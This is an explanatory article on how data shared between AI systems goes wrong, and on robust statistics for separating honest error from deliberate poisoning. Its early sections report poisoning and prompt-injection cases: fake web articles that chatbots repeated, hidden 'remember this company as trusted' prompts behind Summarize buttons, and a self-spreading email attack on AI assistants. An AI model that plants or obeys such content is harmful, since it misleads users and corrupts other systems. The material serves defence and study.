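# Telling honest error from deliberate poisoning in data shared between AI systems

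## How data shared between AI systems goes wrong

AI systems take much of their information from other AI systems. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, may learn from web pages that an earlier model wrote. Several hospitals may combine what their own models have learned into one diagnostic model. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a database or an email account, may act on notes that another agent wrote. The receiving system often has little information beyond the data itself.

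AI systems share records such as sentences, measurements, stored notes and lists of numbers from inside a model, and some of these records are wrong. An *honest error* is a wrong record produced without intent to mislead. *Poisoning* is deliberately adding or altering records to change what a receiving system learns or does. Computer security and statistics both bear on whether a receiver can tell the two apart and whether it should treat them differently. Statisticians were dealing with bad observations long before computer networks existed.

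### The channels

Developers train language models on text that programs called crawlers collect from the web, and on synthetic text that other models generate for the purpose. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced one mistake into language models. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined the word "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up in some Iranian papers, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers then gave several language models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, as did the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what they knew of the training sets, the researchers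 identified Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, as the most likely point of entry.

Unlike anyone in that story, the people behind Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, intend harm. According to Futurism, they want AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data that will sabotage the models trained on it. Their stated aim is not evidence of a measured effect on a model.

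In federated learning, participants share model updates instead of text. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how a central server sends each participant, such as a hospital or a phone, a copy of a shared model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and returns only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. The server combines the changes, commonly by averaging, and sends out the new version. If one hospital labels its scans by an outdated code book, its update will pull the shared model towards the old codes, and the server has no direct way to notice because it never receives the scans. A hostile participant who deliberately mislabelled the same scans in the same way would send the same update. Participants' data differ a good deal even without mistakes, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues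 warn that attackers can exploit these differences.

Many chatbots also retrieve documents from a private store or a web search while they answer, and base their replies on them. Another AI system's output can then affect a reply immediately, with no training in between. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by The Guardian in which the model cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by the AI of Elon Musk's company xAI, on some contentious topics, including the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company. An error in a Grokipedia article can reach a chatbot's answer this way even if no one planted it.

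Planting false information can be very easy. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain explains how he misled both ChatGPT and Google's AI by posting an article on his own little-visited website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The article included a contest in South Dakota that he had invented. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

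Such successes make good stories and probably give too bleak a picture. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested AI tools on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results may differ from Germain's partly because many people have written rebuttals of state propaganda, while nobody had written one of the South Dakota contest.

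An agent with persistent memory also stores what it learned in one session and retrieves it in later ones. When a team shares one agent, what it stores from one user can affect its answers to another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an agent that answers questions about patient records. User A asks how many patients there were last year and gets the right answer, zero. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and gets the right answer, two. The agent stores that explanation. When User C asks the original question, meaning the calendar year, the agent gives the wrong answer, two.

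To test this, Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such conventions by hand, each sensible in its own setting, and paired them with related tasks that the agent had solved correctly without them. They ran every pair three times. With the convention in shared memory or in a shared conversation, between 57% and 71% of the later runs went wrong, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose conventions that could conflict with the later tasks, so the figures measure how readily a stored note spreads once it is relevant, not how often teams run into the problem in ordinary use.

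Deliberate poisoning is already a marketing technique. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which requests a summary and includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers counted 50 different such prompts from 31 companies. These were attempts, and their success varied by assistant and changed as protections improved.

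Agents also send one another messages directly, with no store in between. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe a hypothetical accident in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, taken from a list of threats they drew up with the help of generative AI. One agent reads the wrong user number out of a conversation and passes it on, and the next agent treats the number as valid and looks up the wrong person's accounts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes a working demonstration of an attack. Researchers wrote an email whose text causes an AI email assistant to copy that text into messages to its user's contacts, whose assistants do the same without any recipient having to click on anything.

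### Cause and behaviour

Sorting these cases into accidents and attacks, and expecting the accidents to be milder, confuses the cause of an error with its statistical behaviour. The cause is whether somebody intended the error. The statistical behaviour is whether errors are independent, so that knowing one record's error gives no hint about another's; whether they centre on the truth, so that errors in opposite directions tend to cancel; and whether they depend on the data, so that what a record contains affects whether and how it goes wrong.

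Innocent errors can be shared between models, depend on the data, and lean in one direction. Models from two competing companies reproduce "vegetative electron microscopy", most likely because both learned from the same crawl. Their errors are not independent, so asking a second model would be no check on the first. The "last year" note affects only questions that contain that phrase or something close to it. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which agents' stored notes sometimes expressed a claim with more confidence than the user had. Nobody planned this either, but errors of this kind lean towards certainty, so collecting more such notes would not correct them.

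Deliberate corruption can be harmless by the same standard. A vandal might add a random number to every measurement in a shared file, drawing each number independently from a distribution centred on zero, without looking at the measurements. Each measurement would be less accurate, but the errors would largely cancel when someone averaged enough of them.

An honest error and a deliberate attack can leave the same record. Yang and colleagues note that others had already attacked shared agent memory through ordinary queries. An attacker who wanted to spoil the patient counts could have typed the same clarification as User B, and User C would have received the same wrong answer.

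Theorems about bad data guarantee that the error of a result stays within some bound if the records meet certain conditions. These conditions may concern how many records are bad, whether their errors are independent, and what the corruption may depend on, but they don't include motives. A method proved safe against a clever attacker who controls a tenth of the records is therefore also safe against any accident that spoils a tenth of them. A method that needs independent errors fails when a shared software bug makes thousands of records wrong together, just as it would fail against a coordinated attack.

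Knowing whether errors are honest or deliberate still helps predict what pattern they will follow. Thousands of strangers making typing errors have no reason to err in the same direction, but an attacker benefits from making the errors point the same way and from changing tactics once a defence is in place. This is only a rough guide, as the innocent cases above show, and intent can be hard to establish. All the companies in Microsoft's sample were real businesses, not criminal groups. A firm that tells an assistant to remember it as a trusted source is trying to change what the assistant does, which makes the act poisoning, but the firm may sincerely believe it deserves the trust.

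### Samples, distributions and estimators

Describing behaviour precisely requires a few statistical terms. A *distribution* gives the values a record could take and how probable they are. A *sample* is the set of records observed, which statisticians treat as draws from a distribution. The *mean* of a sample is its average. A distribution also has a mean, which is the value that sample averages approach as the samples grow. The *standard deviation* measures scatter. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and for most purposes one can think of it as the typical distance. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

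An *estimator* is a rule that turns a set of records into a guess at an unknown quantity. Examples are the average and the median, which is the middle value when the records are sorted by size. A fresh sample would give a somewhat different guess, and an estimator's *bias* is the gap between the truth and the average of its guesses over many fresh samples. If a kitchen scale reads 20 grams too heavy and also wobbles a little, averaging a thousand weighings of the same bag of flour removes almost all of the wobble but leaves the 20-gram error. An estimator is *consistent* if its error shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. Averaging would be consistent if the scale only wobbled, but it isn't consistent here because more weighings don't reduce the 20-gram error.

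The basic measure of partly bad data is the *contamination fraction*, ε (epsilon), which is the share of records that do not come from the distribution of interest. Yang and colleagues instead report the percentages of later runs that a stored note spoiled. One bad note in a large memory makes for a tiny ε but can still spoil many answers.

The last term, *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and a bent coin with probability 0.6, the distance between them is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no possible outcome in common. When it is small, a single draw is weak evidence about which distribution it came from, which makes it harder for a receiver to work out where a suspicious record originated.

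### Ten thousand reports

Suppose 10,000 systems each report the temperature of a lake, in degrees, to a receiver. The 9,000 good reports are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean is the true temperature and whose standard deviation is 1. The other 1,000 are bad, so the fraction of bad reports, ε, is 0.1.

A report is "bad" here if it did not come from the distribution that produced the 9,000 "good" ones, regardless of its accuracy. Some good reports will miss by two degrees or more, and a bad report may, by luck or by design, be closer to the truth than most good ones.

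The 1,000 bad reports could have many causes. They may come from cheap thermometers whose readings scatter more widely around the right value, or from systems that all copied one faulty calibration file and read three degrees warm. An attacker may also control them and have picked their values after reading the 9,000 good reports. If the attacker chose values three degrees too warm with the usual scatter, the reports would look just like those from the faulty file.

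The receiver gets a list of 10,000 numbers without labels showing which reports are bad, and it may not know how many are. Can it tell from the list why they are bad? If not, how accurately can it estimate the true temperature, and would knowing the reason improve the estimate?

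## Models of contaminated data, from random noise to an informed adversary

How well we can estimate the lake's true temperature depends on what the 1,000 bad reports may look like. Statisticians describe this with a *contamination model*, a set of rules for how records go wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Robust Statistics* lists three things we need to know before such a problem makes sense: what the clean data look like, which quantity to estimate, and what kinds of contamination to expect. The lake example already gives the first two, so we only need to specify the contamination.

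The American statistician John Tukey brought contamination models to prominence with a 1960 paper on sampling from contaminated distributions. Newcomb had already described measurement errors as a mixture of normal distributions of different widths in 1886. But Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, says Tukey was apparently the first to see how badly some standard methods perform when data depart from their assumptions in ways that look negligible. Tukey argued that people notice gross departures anyway, so the ones to worry about are those they can barely detect. Huber turned the idea into a general theory in a 1964 paper, which Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls the founding paper of the subject.

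### Errors around the right value

In the mildest model, every report is centred on the truth and only the precision varies. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies this *subset-of-signals* model. Each report comes from a normal distribution whose mean is the true temperature, but each has its own standard deviation, which the receiver does not know. At least a given share of the reports have a standard deviation of 1 or less, and the rest can have any standard deviation. An adversary may choose the standard deviations, but must do so before the readings exist and cannot move the mean. In one of the paper's examples, many people rate a product. Each rating is centred on the product's true value, and ratings from people who know the product well vary less.

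Readings from the lake's cheap thermometers fit this model. The vandal's zero-centred noise also fits if it follows a bell curve and leaves part of the file unchanged.

In *heavy-tailed* data, extreme values occur naturally, without any corruption. Most of an agent's jobs might finish in minutes while a few run for days, and those few belong in the average. In contaminated data, an extreme value may carry no useful information. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats heavy tails and contamination as separate problems, though similar algorithms handle both. A receiver cannot tell from the data alone whether an extreme record is corrupt or clean without assuming something about the clean distribution.

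The two models of honest scatter can also produce the same data. If the quality of each thermometer varies at random, the pooled reports look exactly like draws from a single distribution with heavier tails than the normal. The receiver then cannot tell whether it has a mixture of good and bad thermometers or one kind that occasionally misses by a lot.

### Errors around the wrong value

Suppose some reports centre on the wrong temperature. A good report is x = μ + y, where μ is the true mean and y is random scatter. Under *mean-shift contamination*, a report is bad with probability ε, and a bad report is x = z + y, where y is the same kind of scatter and z can take any value and can differ from one bad report to another. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose the distribution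 of z.

The lake's faulty calibration file is one example of this. Another would be an intruder who changed the thermometers' offsets but could not control their random fluctuations. This restriction on the fluctuations has a large effect on the accuracy one can reach.

*Huber contamination* drops that restriction. If D is the clean distribution and E is any other distribution at all, the receiver gets independent draws from the mixture

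X = (1 − ε)D + εE.

In other words, a biased coin flip determines whether each record comes from D or E. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 reports, the number of bad ones is random, usually within a few dozen of 1,000. If some thermometers reported in Fahrenheit, for example, their readings would be far too high and scatter 1.8 times as widely. Huber's model covers this error, but mean-shift contamination does not, because of the wider scatter. Huber's model also covers a broken device that sends 40 every time.

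Huber's model can describe attacks as well as accidents, even though its bad records are independent draws from one fixed distribution, E. The errors need not cancel, since E can lie entirely on the warm side of the truth. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) states that an adversary may choose E knowing both the true distribution and the receiver's algorithm. Such an attacker lacks only a view of the sample. The faulty calibration file and an attacker who imitates it have the same E, so the same theorems apply to both.

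The same textbook points out that someone who knows the random process behind the errors can treat it as another part of the model and look for ways to cancel its effects, but that in many applications nobody understands the source of error that well. An unrestricted E requires no such knowledge, only a limit on how often errors occur.

### Adding, removing and replacing records

Huber's model is *additive*, meaning that bad records join the data but the good ones are still a fair sample of D. In *subtractive* contamination, good records disappear, and which ones disappear may depend on their values. This can happen by accident, as when thermometer batteries fail in cold water, or on purpose, as when a relay drops reports its owner dislikes.

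Removing reports does limited damage to an average. Deleting the warmest tenth of 10,000 clean reports lowers the average by about 0.2 degrees, while adding a single report of a million degrees raises it by about 100. But removal leaves no false record, so someone who checked every remaining report against its thermometer would find nothing wrong.

Under *general* contamination, an adversary can both remove up to a fraction ε of the probability in the clean distribution D and put the same amount elsewhere. The resulting distributions are exactly those within total variation distance ε of D, which is why that distance appears often in the theory.

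An honest fault can require this wider model. If all 10,000 thermometers had a ceiling about 1.3 degrees above the true temperature and recorded anything warmer as the ceiling value, about a tenth of the readings would hit it. Huber's model with ε = 0.1 covers an attacker who knows the algorithm, but it cannot describe this fault. It always keeps at least nine tenths of the clean probability everywhere, while the ceiling removes all the probability above it.

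All these models assume that most records are untouched. If every thermometer reads a tenth of a degree warm, the share of bad records is 100% and a bound based on that share is useless. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, handle such cases by limiting how far records move on average (the Wasserstein distance) instead of how many move. For the mean this is almost trivial, since moving the records by a tenth of a degree on average cannot shift the mean by more than that. They find the limit more useful for harder tasks, such as fitting a line to the data.

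### What the adversary has seen

The remaining models differ in what the adversary knows. An *oblivious adversary* knows the true distribution and the algorithm but must commit to its corruptions before anyone draws the sample. In the version that Canonne and colleagues use, this adversary chooses which positions in the list to corrupt and what to write there. Unlike draws from Huber's E, these values can be coordinated. An attacker could space 1,000 false temperatures evenly between two values, whereas independent draws would leave clumps and gaps. A ramp of test values that an engineer forgot to delete would be just as evenly spaced.

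*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) uses "oblivious" in a second sense. Its oblivious adversary picks any distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, and the receiver gets independent draws from that distribution. This adversary can empty a chosen region, as the thermometers' ceiling does, but cannot coordinate individual records. The adversary of Canonne and colleagues can coordinate records but removes good ones only at random. Neither model is a special case of the other, though in both the adversary acts without seeing the sample.

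An *adaptive adversary* reads an entire sample of n clean records, then replaces up to a fraction ε of them with anything it likes. Statisticians also call this model *strong contamination*. Suppose an attacker who controls 1,000 of the lake reports wants the average of all 10,000 to be exactly 15 degrees. An adaptive attacker adds up the other 9,000 and chooses false reports that make up the difference. An oblivious attacker has to guess that sum from the true temperature, and will typically miss the target by about a hundredth of a degree.

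Honest processes can be adaptive too. A maintenance agent might read the whole file, decide that the 1,000 warmest readings must be faults, and overwrite them with last year's average. This meets the definition because the agent chose which records to change after inspecting the sample.

The models form a hierarchy, apart from small differences over whether the number of bad records is fixed or random. Mean-shift contamination is a special case of Huber's model, which is a special case of both oblivious models, and an adaptive adversary can do whatever either oblivious adversary can. A guarantee proved against the adaptive adversary therefore holds for all the other models in the hierarchy. The subset-of-signals model fits only partly. If nine tenths of the thermometers have a standard deviation of exactly 1, an oblivious adversary could have produced the readings from the other tenth, but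 the model also allows for data in which precise thermometers are a small minority. Heavy tails are outside the hierarchy because they are a property of the clean data.

### Wrong labels

Much of the data AI systems learn from is made up of *labelled* examples, each of which pairs an input with an answer, such as a scan with a diagnosis. The learner looks for a rule that predicts the answer for new inputs. Computer scientists developed models of errors in such data largely independently of the statisticians.

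*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced *random classification noise*. In its example, a customs official is learning to recognise smugglers by sight and, during training, has every traveller searched to find out who is smuggling. Occasionally the search misses a stash, or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. Each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. That probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information about who smuggles. Angluin and Laird note that their model does not fit a noisy transmission line, which can garble the description of the traveller along with the label, so that the learner sees the wrong distribution of travellers.

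Annotators find some cases harder than others. *Massart noise* models this by letting the probability of a wrong label vary from record to record. That probability must stay under a fixed bound below one half, so the right label is always more likely than the wrong one. For example, annotators might mislabel a blurred scan 30% of the time and a sharp one 2%.

*Adversarial label noise* lacks that protection. An adversary may change any labels, up to an overall share of ε, but cannot change the inputs. Blanc and Valiant note that the usual version, *agnostic* noise, is oblivious, and that the adaptive version is also called *nasty classification noise*.

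The same mistake by the hospital with the outdated code book can require different models, depending on how many other hospitals treat the disease. If ten hospitals of similar size treat it and one of them miscodes it, about a tenth of the pooled scans of that disease carry the wrong label, which Massart noise can describe. If that hospital is the only one that treats the disease, every label for it is wrong, and the error requires the adversarial model.

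In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a noise model "benign" if the noise affects all examples in the same way and "adversarial" if an adversary may corrupt different examples differently. These terms describe how the noise affects the examples, whatever the motive of the person who caused it. A saboteur who rolls a die to decide whether to flip each label produces benign noise, while the well-meaning hospital may produce adversarial noise.

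Leslie Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) had already considered errors in the inputs too. In its model, now called *malicious noise*, the toss of a biased coin determines whether each example is correct or made up by the adversary, both input and label. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues also define a *strong* version, in which the adversary sees the whole data set and all the coin tosses before making anything up, though chance still determines which examples it can replace.

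An adversary can poison data using only correctly labelled examples. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that an adversary limited to substituting such examples can still raise the trained system's error on one particular test case. The harm comes from which examples the adversary selects, so checking the labels one at a time would find nothing wrong.

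*Nasty noise* is another name for the adaptive adversary model, in which the adversary sees the whole data set and picks which examples to replace. This choice lets the adversary remove inconvenient evidence. Suppose a shared memory holds one correct record that marks an account as closed. If chance does not give a malicious adversary control of that record, the adversary can only insert another that marks the account as open. A reader who finds both knows that at least one is false. A nasty adversary can overwrite the original, so the reader finds no contradiction. Blanc, Huang and colleagues use this difference to construct learning problems in which nasty noise does far more harm than malicious noise.

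Random classification noise is the special case of Massart noise in which every label has the same probability of being flipped. Massart noise is a special case of both adversarial label noise and malicious noise, and nasty noise covers all of them, again apart from small differences in how one counts the bad records. At the same noise rate, neither adversarial label noise nor malicious noise is a special case of the other. Of the two, only malicious noise allows invented inputs. But under adversarial label noise, every label for a rare disease can be wrong, whereas malicious noise leaves most of the correct examples of that disease intact because coin tosses determine which records can be corrupted.

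In the table, "picker" means whoever or whatever determines the errors, intentionally or not. The knowledge listed is the most the picker can have under each model.

| Model | Who picks the records | Who picks the values | What the picker knows | Honest example | Hostile example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-of-signals | Picker, in advance | Chance, centred on the truth | True mean, but not the sample | Thermometers of mixed quality | Vandal adds zero-centred normal noise to part of a file |
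| Heavy-tailed data | Nobody; all records follow one distribution | Chance | Nothing | A few jobs run for days | Vandal adds zero-centred noise, occasionally huge, to every record |
| Mean-shift | Chance | Picker sets the centre, chance the scatter | True distribution, but not the sample | Faulty calibration file | Intruder changes sensor offsets |
| Huber | Chance | Independent draws from a distribution the picker sets | True distribution and algorithm, but not the sample | Some devices report in Fahrenheit | Bots send false values from one script |
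| Oblivious adversary | Picker, in advance | Picker, in advance | True distribution and algorithm, but not the sample | Thermometers with a ceiling; forgotten test values | Attacker prepares coordinated false reports |
| Adaptive adversary | Picker, after seeing the sample | Picker | Everything, including the sample | Clean-up agent overwrites the warmest tenth | Insider edits the finished file |
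| Random classification noise | Chance, at equal odds | Chance flips the label | Nothing | Annotators' slips of the finger | Saboteur flips labels by rolling a die |
| Massart noise | Chance, at odds that vary up to a bound | Chance flips the label | The input and its true label | Annotators err more on blurred scans | Annotator flips a random few of the hard cases |
| Adversarial label noise | Picker | Picker, labels only | True distribution; in the adaptive version, the sample | Outdated code book at the only hospital treating a disease | Annotator mislabels every scan of one disease |
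| Malicious noise | Chance | Picker, input and label | Earlier records; in the strong version, all records | Software bug fills random records with copies of earlier ones | Attacker gains control of a random tenth of contributors |
| Nasty noise | Picker, after seeing the data | Picker, input and label | Everything, including the sample | Script resolves conflicts by overwriting the correct record | Insider rewrites the records that matter most |

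## How large a share of bad data an estimator can survive

The receiver at the lake could average its 10,000 reports, take their median, or combine them in some other way. One way to compare these estimators is by their *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad records that can drive an estimator arbitrarily far from the truth.

Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" in a 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls having worked out how estimates respond to tiny amounts of contamination and needing to know how far those calculations would hold as the amount grew. Hampel defined the breakdown point for distributions rather than lists of records, as the smallest distance from the true distribution within which other distributions can push the estimate past any bound. The distance used is often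 total variation, but Hampel used the Prohorov distance, which also treats a slight movement of every record as a small change.

David Donoho and Peter Huber published a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Let x be a list of n records, T(x) the estimate from it, and y any list that differs from x in at most k records. The breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k at which the gap between T(y) and T(x) has no upper limit.

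### Means, medians and trimming

One bad report can shift an average by any amount, because its effect grows in proportion to its error. The mean of n reports therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

The median tolerates much more bad data. Suppose 4,999 of 10,000 reports are a million degrees too warm. The 5,001 good reports come first in the sorted list, so the two middle values are both good, and the median is their midpoint. If one more of the 10,000 reports is false, one of the middle values is false too, and the median can be arbitrarily wrong. Its breakdown point is therefore one half. Davies and Gather (2007) state in *The Breakdown Point* that for n reports it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number and divided by n.

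A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the records from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. If the receiver drops 1,000 reports from each end, it removes 1,000 enormous false reports, but a 1,001st stays in the average. For long lists the breakdown point equals the share trimmed from each end, not the total share trimmed. This matters when honest errors all lie on one side. Say the lake is at 15 degrees Celsius and 1,000 thermometers report in Fahrenheit, with readings around 59. A receiver that expects a tenth of its reports to be bad, and trims 5% from each end, removes only half of the Fahrenheit readings. Its estimate is about 2.5 degrees too high.

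A common alternative is to discard any report more than three standard deviations from the mean, but two false reports can defeat this rule because bad reports also inflate the standard deviation. In a list of 10,000 reports, one of a billion degrees raises the standard deviation to about ten million. The rule removes that report but keeps another false one of ten million degrees, which raises the average by 1,000. Repeating the rule until it finds nothing more to discard would catch both, but it would not catch 1,000 false reports that all give the same huge value. Those reports raise the mean and the standard deviation so much that they lie just under three standard deviations from the mean. Hampel reports that breakdown points explained why some rejection rules had done unexpectedly badly in tests.

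### Why one half is the limit

No translation-equivariant estimator can survive a larger share of bad data than the median. An estimator is *translation-equivariant* if adding c degrees to every report raises the estimate by c, as it does for the mean, the median and the trimmed mean.

Suppose someone replaces 5,000 of the reports with copies of the other 5,000, each 20 degrees warmer. The receiver now has one cluster of reports around 15 degrees and another of the same shape around 35. The lake could be at 15 degrees and the warm reports false, or at 35 and the cold ones false. Both cases produce the same list and therefore the same estimate, which must be at least 10 degrees wrong in one of them. If the shift were 2,000 degrees, the estimate would be at least 1,000 degrees wrong in one of them.

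Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, gives the proof in one line. Split a clean list into halves A and B, and write A + c for the half A with every report raised by c. For any translation-equivariant T,

T(A + c, B) − T(A, B − c) = c,

because adding c to every report in (A, B − c) gives (A + c, B). Each of these lists differs from the clean one in only half of its reports. The two estimates are c apart, so at least one of them is c/2 or more away from T(A, B), and c can be as large as one likes.

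Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, doubted that this explains as much as it seems to. They took the numbers 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 together with the same three numbers raised by a large amount. Every translation-equivariant estimator breaks down on that list. But if 1.51 replaces 1.5 in the raised half, the halves no longer match, and one can construct a translation-equivariant estimator that does not break down there. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, was less convinced, since breakdown is "a worst-case concept" and one list that causes it is enough. Hampel guessed that the constructed estimator would break down at a contamination of about 0.005 if small shifts in the values also counted as contamination. An attacker who can copy records exactly also has no reason to introduce a mismatch that would help the receiver.

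The definition covers every list that k replacements could produce, and only the most harmful one counts. It makes no difference why the replacements happened or how probable they were. The breakdown point "has nothing to do with the distribution", as Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, puts it. (Networks whose members must also agree with one another have separate limits on the number of faulty participants.)

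Knowledge from outside the list can formally remove the limit. Davies and Gather point out that someone who knows the possible range of the answer can reach a breakdown point of 1. If the lake is always between 0 and 30 degrees, the receiver can cap its estimate at those values, and even 10,000 false reports cannot push it further. But a breakdown point of 1 does not show that an estimator is useful, because one that always answers "15" has it too. Oja suggests instead that an estimator breaks down once the set of answers that bad records can produce no longer depends on the good ones. By that definition, capping the median does not raise its breakdown point, and the constant estimator has broken down even with no bad records. Oja's definition is more informative for probabilities and yes-or-no votes, which have built-in limits.

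### When a small minority is enough

An attacker that controls 90% of the reports decides the answer. It can send 9,000 reports scattered in a bell curve around 25 degrees, and a receiver that sees only the list has good reason to believe them.

The same share of bad reports can be nearly harmless if their errors are of a different kind. In the subset-of-signals model, where all reports centre on the truth, let α be the share with a standard deviation of 1 or less. Suppose α is 0.1 and the other 9,000 thermometers are so poor that their readings land almost anywhere, above or below the truth with equal probability. By chance, one side will typically have about 95 more of these readings than the other. But the precise reports lie near the truth at a density of about 400 per degree, so the median has to move only about 0.12 degrees to make up the difference. The median is therefore quite accurate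 here with 90% of the data bad, even though its breakdown point is one half.

The median fails when the number of precise reports falls far below the square root of the total, because the imbalance among the imprecise ones then outweighs them. The estimator in Compton and Valiant's *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances* (2023) needs only about N^(1/4) precise reports out of N, up to logarithmic factors, for its error to shrink towards zero, whereas earlier methods needed about N^(1/2).

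Their algorithm looks for a temperature with about as many reports just above it as just below. This balance also occurs wherever the reports are spread evenly, so the algorithm moves the candidate slightly to each side and counts again. Near the true temperature, this move unbalances the counts, because a candidate slightly too cold has noticeably more reports just above it than just below. Each candidate that passes this test yields an interval that very probably contains the true temperature. The algorithm repeats the test at several scales and takes the overlap of the intervals.

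Looking for balance works better than the older method of looking for the densest cluster. If the search window moves slightly off the truth, it loses a few reports at one edge and gains almost as many at the other, so the total barely changes, but the balance between the two sides changes in direct proportion to the movement. Even when all 10,000 thermometers are equally good, the densest-cluster method has an error of around 0.05 degrees, compared with around 0.01 for the mean.

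Diakonikolas and colleagues write the error of Compton and Valiant's estimator as f(α, N). Leaving out a factor that is some power of log(N/α), it is

f(α, N) = α^(−2/3) · N^(−1/2) when α is between N^(−3/4) and 1,

f(α, N) = α^(−2) · N^(−3/2) when α is between roughly (log N)/N and N^(−3/4).

The guarantee does not hold for smaller α. Earlier work had shown that, over most of the range where it does hold, no estimator can do better except by logarithmic factors. With 10,000 reports of which a tenth are precise, α^(−2/3) is 4.6 and N^(−1/2) is 0.01, so the error is about 0.046 degrees before the logarithmic factor. A receiver that knew which 1,000 thermometers were precise could average those alone, and its typical error would be 0.032 degrees, which is not much smaller.

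In a million reports, a fraction of (log N)/N is about 14 precise ones, or some fixed multiple of 14, since the theorem doesn't specify the constant. With 14, the error would be large, around five degrees before the logarithmic factor, but it would be bounded even though more than 99.99% of the reports were nearly worthless. Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the result to D quantities at once. The error is then f(α, N) + √(D/(αN)), up to logarithmic factors, and the added term is the usual error of an average over αN precise reports.

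This works even with untrustworthy thermometers, provided their errors are independent and their readings share a centre. It would not help against 9,000 thermometers with the same faulty calibration file, because their errors would not be independent.

### Fitting a rule to mostly bad data

A small minority of good data can also be enough in linear regression, where each record pairs inputs with an output and the learner estimates how much each input contributes. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) treats the regression form of the subset-of-signals model as roughly a special case of *independent noise*, meaning errors drawn without regard to the data. Many papers call this "oblivious" noise. This noise is weaker than an oblivious adversary, who can replace whole records, because it only adds errors to the outputs.

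d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, let a share α of the errors be at most 1 in size and the rest be as large as one likes. They analysed an estimator that minimises the Huber loss. For a record that misses the fitted line by t, this penalty is t²/2 if t is no larger than 2 and 2t − 2 if it is larger, so a record that misses by a thousand pulls on the line no harder than one that misses by two. If the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, and the number of records n is at least a constant times d/α², where d is the number of inputs, then the squared error is at most of order d/(α²n).

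The clean share can therefore shrink while the estimate improves. Suppose the clean share α is n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, so that it is 10% for 10,000 records and 1% for 100 million. The squared error is then of order d/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the estimator is consistent even though almost all the data eventually become bad. D'Orsi and colleagues note that against an adaptive adversary, the error can go to zero only if the share of bad records does too, and a unique estimate is possible only while that share is below one half.

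With these bell-curve inputs, the estimator can tolerate even errors that lean in one direction. An error of +3 pushes the estimated effect of an input up in records where the input is positive and down where it is negative, and these pushes tend to cancel because the inputs are positive as often as negative. They do not cancel in estimates of a constant such as the lake's temperature, because nine thermometers in ten reading three degrees warm look just like a warmer lake.

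For other kinds of input, d'Orsi and colleagues require errors that are independent and symmetric about zero, and each error must have a probability of at least α of being no larger than 1. They also require the information to be well spread across the records, and some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If only three readings came from the deep end of the lake, large errors in those three would hide the effect of depth however many shallow readings there were.

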